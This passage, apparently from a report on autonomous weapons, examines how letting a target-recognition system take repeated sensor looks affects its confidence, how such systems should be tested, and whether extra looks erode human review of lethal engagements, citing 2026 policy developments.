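The belief is also less reliable when the looks have run out, because running out is evidence that the object may not belong to any class the software knows. Suppose the system stops when one kind of report leads by two, with a maximum of six looks. An object that fits the sensor model uses all six looks without an answer only 0.6% of the time (0.18³). An unfamiliar object that produces each report half the time does so 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Even if only one object in 20 is unfamiliar, unfamiliar objects make up more than half of the cases that end without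 an answer.

For the same reason, the confidence required to engage shouldn't fall as the system runs out of looks. The specification should fix that threshold and let the system leave an object unlabelled, which the sonar planner described earlier couldn't do.

Holding fire isn't always the safe choice. If a ship may be seconds from a missile strike, its commander might choose to engage unidentified fast objects heading for it. A person should make that decision in advance, for a stated area and period. A known danger is that a friendly jet returning to a carrier can fit the same description.

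The Department of Defense also accepts some risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, which doesn't mean never engaging. The definition gives no number for "acceptable", so the specification needs one.

### Testing the whole sequence

Most of the tests described so far score the labels. A test of a system that can look again should instead score each encounter, from the first uncertain result to the final action, because a recogniser may do well on every image and still make serious errors when it combines them.

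The looks should come from recorded passes by a real platform over a real vehicle, kept in their original order and spacing. If the tester picks each look at random from a pool of images, or generates each result from an average error rate, errors that would have occurred together become independent, as they did in Thompson's simulation. The test vehicles should also not be the same individual vehicles as those in the library, and should have different loads, nets and surroundings.

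The number of vehicles matters more than the number of images. If a system makes no wrongful engagements in n independent encounters, the highest true error rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 299 vehicles, the error rate could be as high as 1%. A tester who takes ten looks at each of 30 vehicles might claim 300 trials, but if the looks at each vehicle fail together, there are only 30 independent trials and the error rate could be as high as 9.5%.

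The test also needs vehicles that aren't in the library, including friendly vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys. Their results should be reported in separate rows, because good results on common enemy types can hide bad ones on a rare friendly type. Testers should check whether objects the software rates as 99% likely to be hostile are hostile 99% of the time, and whether this still holds after the fourth or fifth look.

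The test must let time pass while the system looks, so that objects can leave or attack. Suppose that, of 100 hostile vehicles, a single look labels 60 correctly and 10 wrongly and leaves 30 unlabelled. With up to four looks, the system labels 72 correctly and 4 wrongly and leaves 6 unlabelled, while 18 drive away before it decides. Accuracy among labelled vehicles rises from 86% to 95%, but this measure excludes the 18 that drove away. The share of all 100 vehicles labelled correctly rises only from 60% to 72%.

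Finally, testers should force the system to reach its limits by jamming a sensor, cutting the data link or adding decoys, and check that it takes the stated action every time. The directive requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. It also warns that changing how a system moves between operating states may require new operational tests of the whole system. Letting a recogniser return from "uncertain" to "look again" is arguably such a change. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so outsiders will find it hard to check whether this testing happens.

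### Does extra sensing remove a human check?

When a system settles a doubtful case by looking again, it doesn't send that case to a person. In the running example, asking a person only after a "not hostile" report leads to nearly three times as many wrongful engagements as always asking. A designer could present the first policy as more careful because the system looks more often, even though a person sees far fewer of its decisions.

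International rules don't currently prevent a system from taking another look instead of asking an operator. At UN talks in September 2026, US and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for human review before attacks on targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post account relayed by Yu. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that weaker rules could increase civilian casualties and reduce accountability. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a further conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In the US, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

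The reply to this objection is that another look can inform a human check instead of replacing it. In the running example, suppose a wrongful engagement carries a loss of 1,000, as in peacetime, so engaging requires a belief of at least 0.980. An operator who is right 95% of the time and decides alone engages a harmless object in 1.0% of cases and misses a hostile one in 4.0%, for an expected loss of 10.8. If the operator also has an independent look that is right 90% of the time, the evidence justifies engaging only when both indicate "hostile". Wrongful engagements then fall to 0.1%, misses rise to 11.6%, and the expected loss falls to 3.3.

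Letting the system look again works only if a person still has to approve each engagement and has time to consider the new evidence. People were watching throughout the Kabul strike, so their presence isn't enough. A specification can protect this human check by letting further looks cancel an engagement without asking anyone but never authorise one. This raises the rate of missed hostile objects, which a force under attack may be unwilling to accept.
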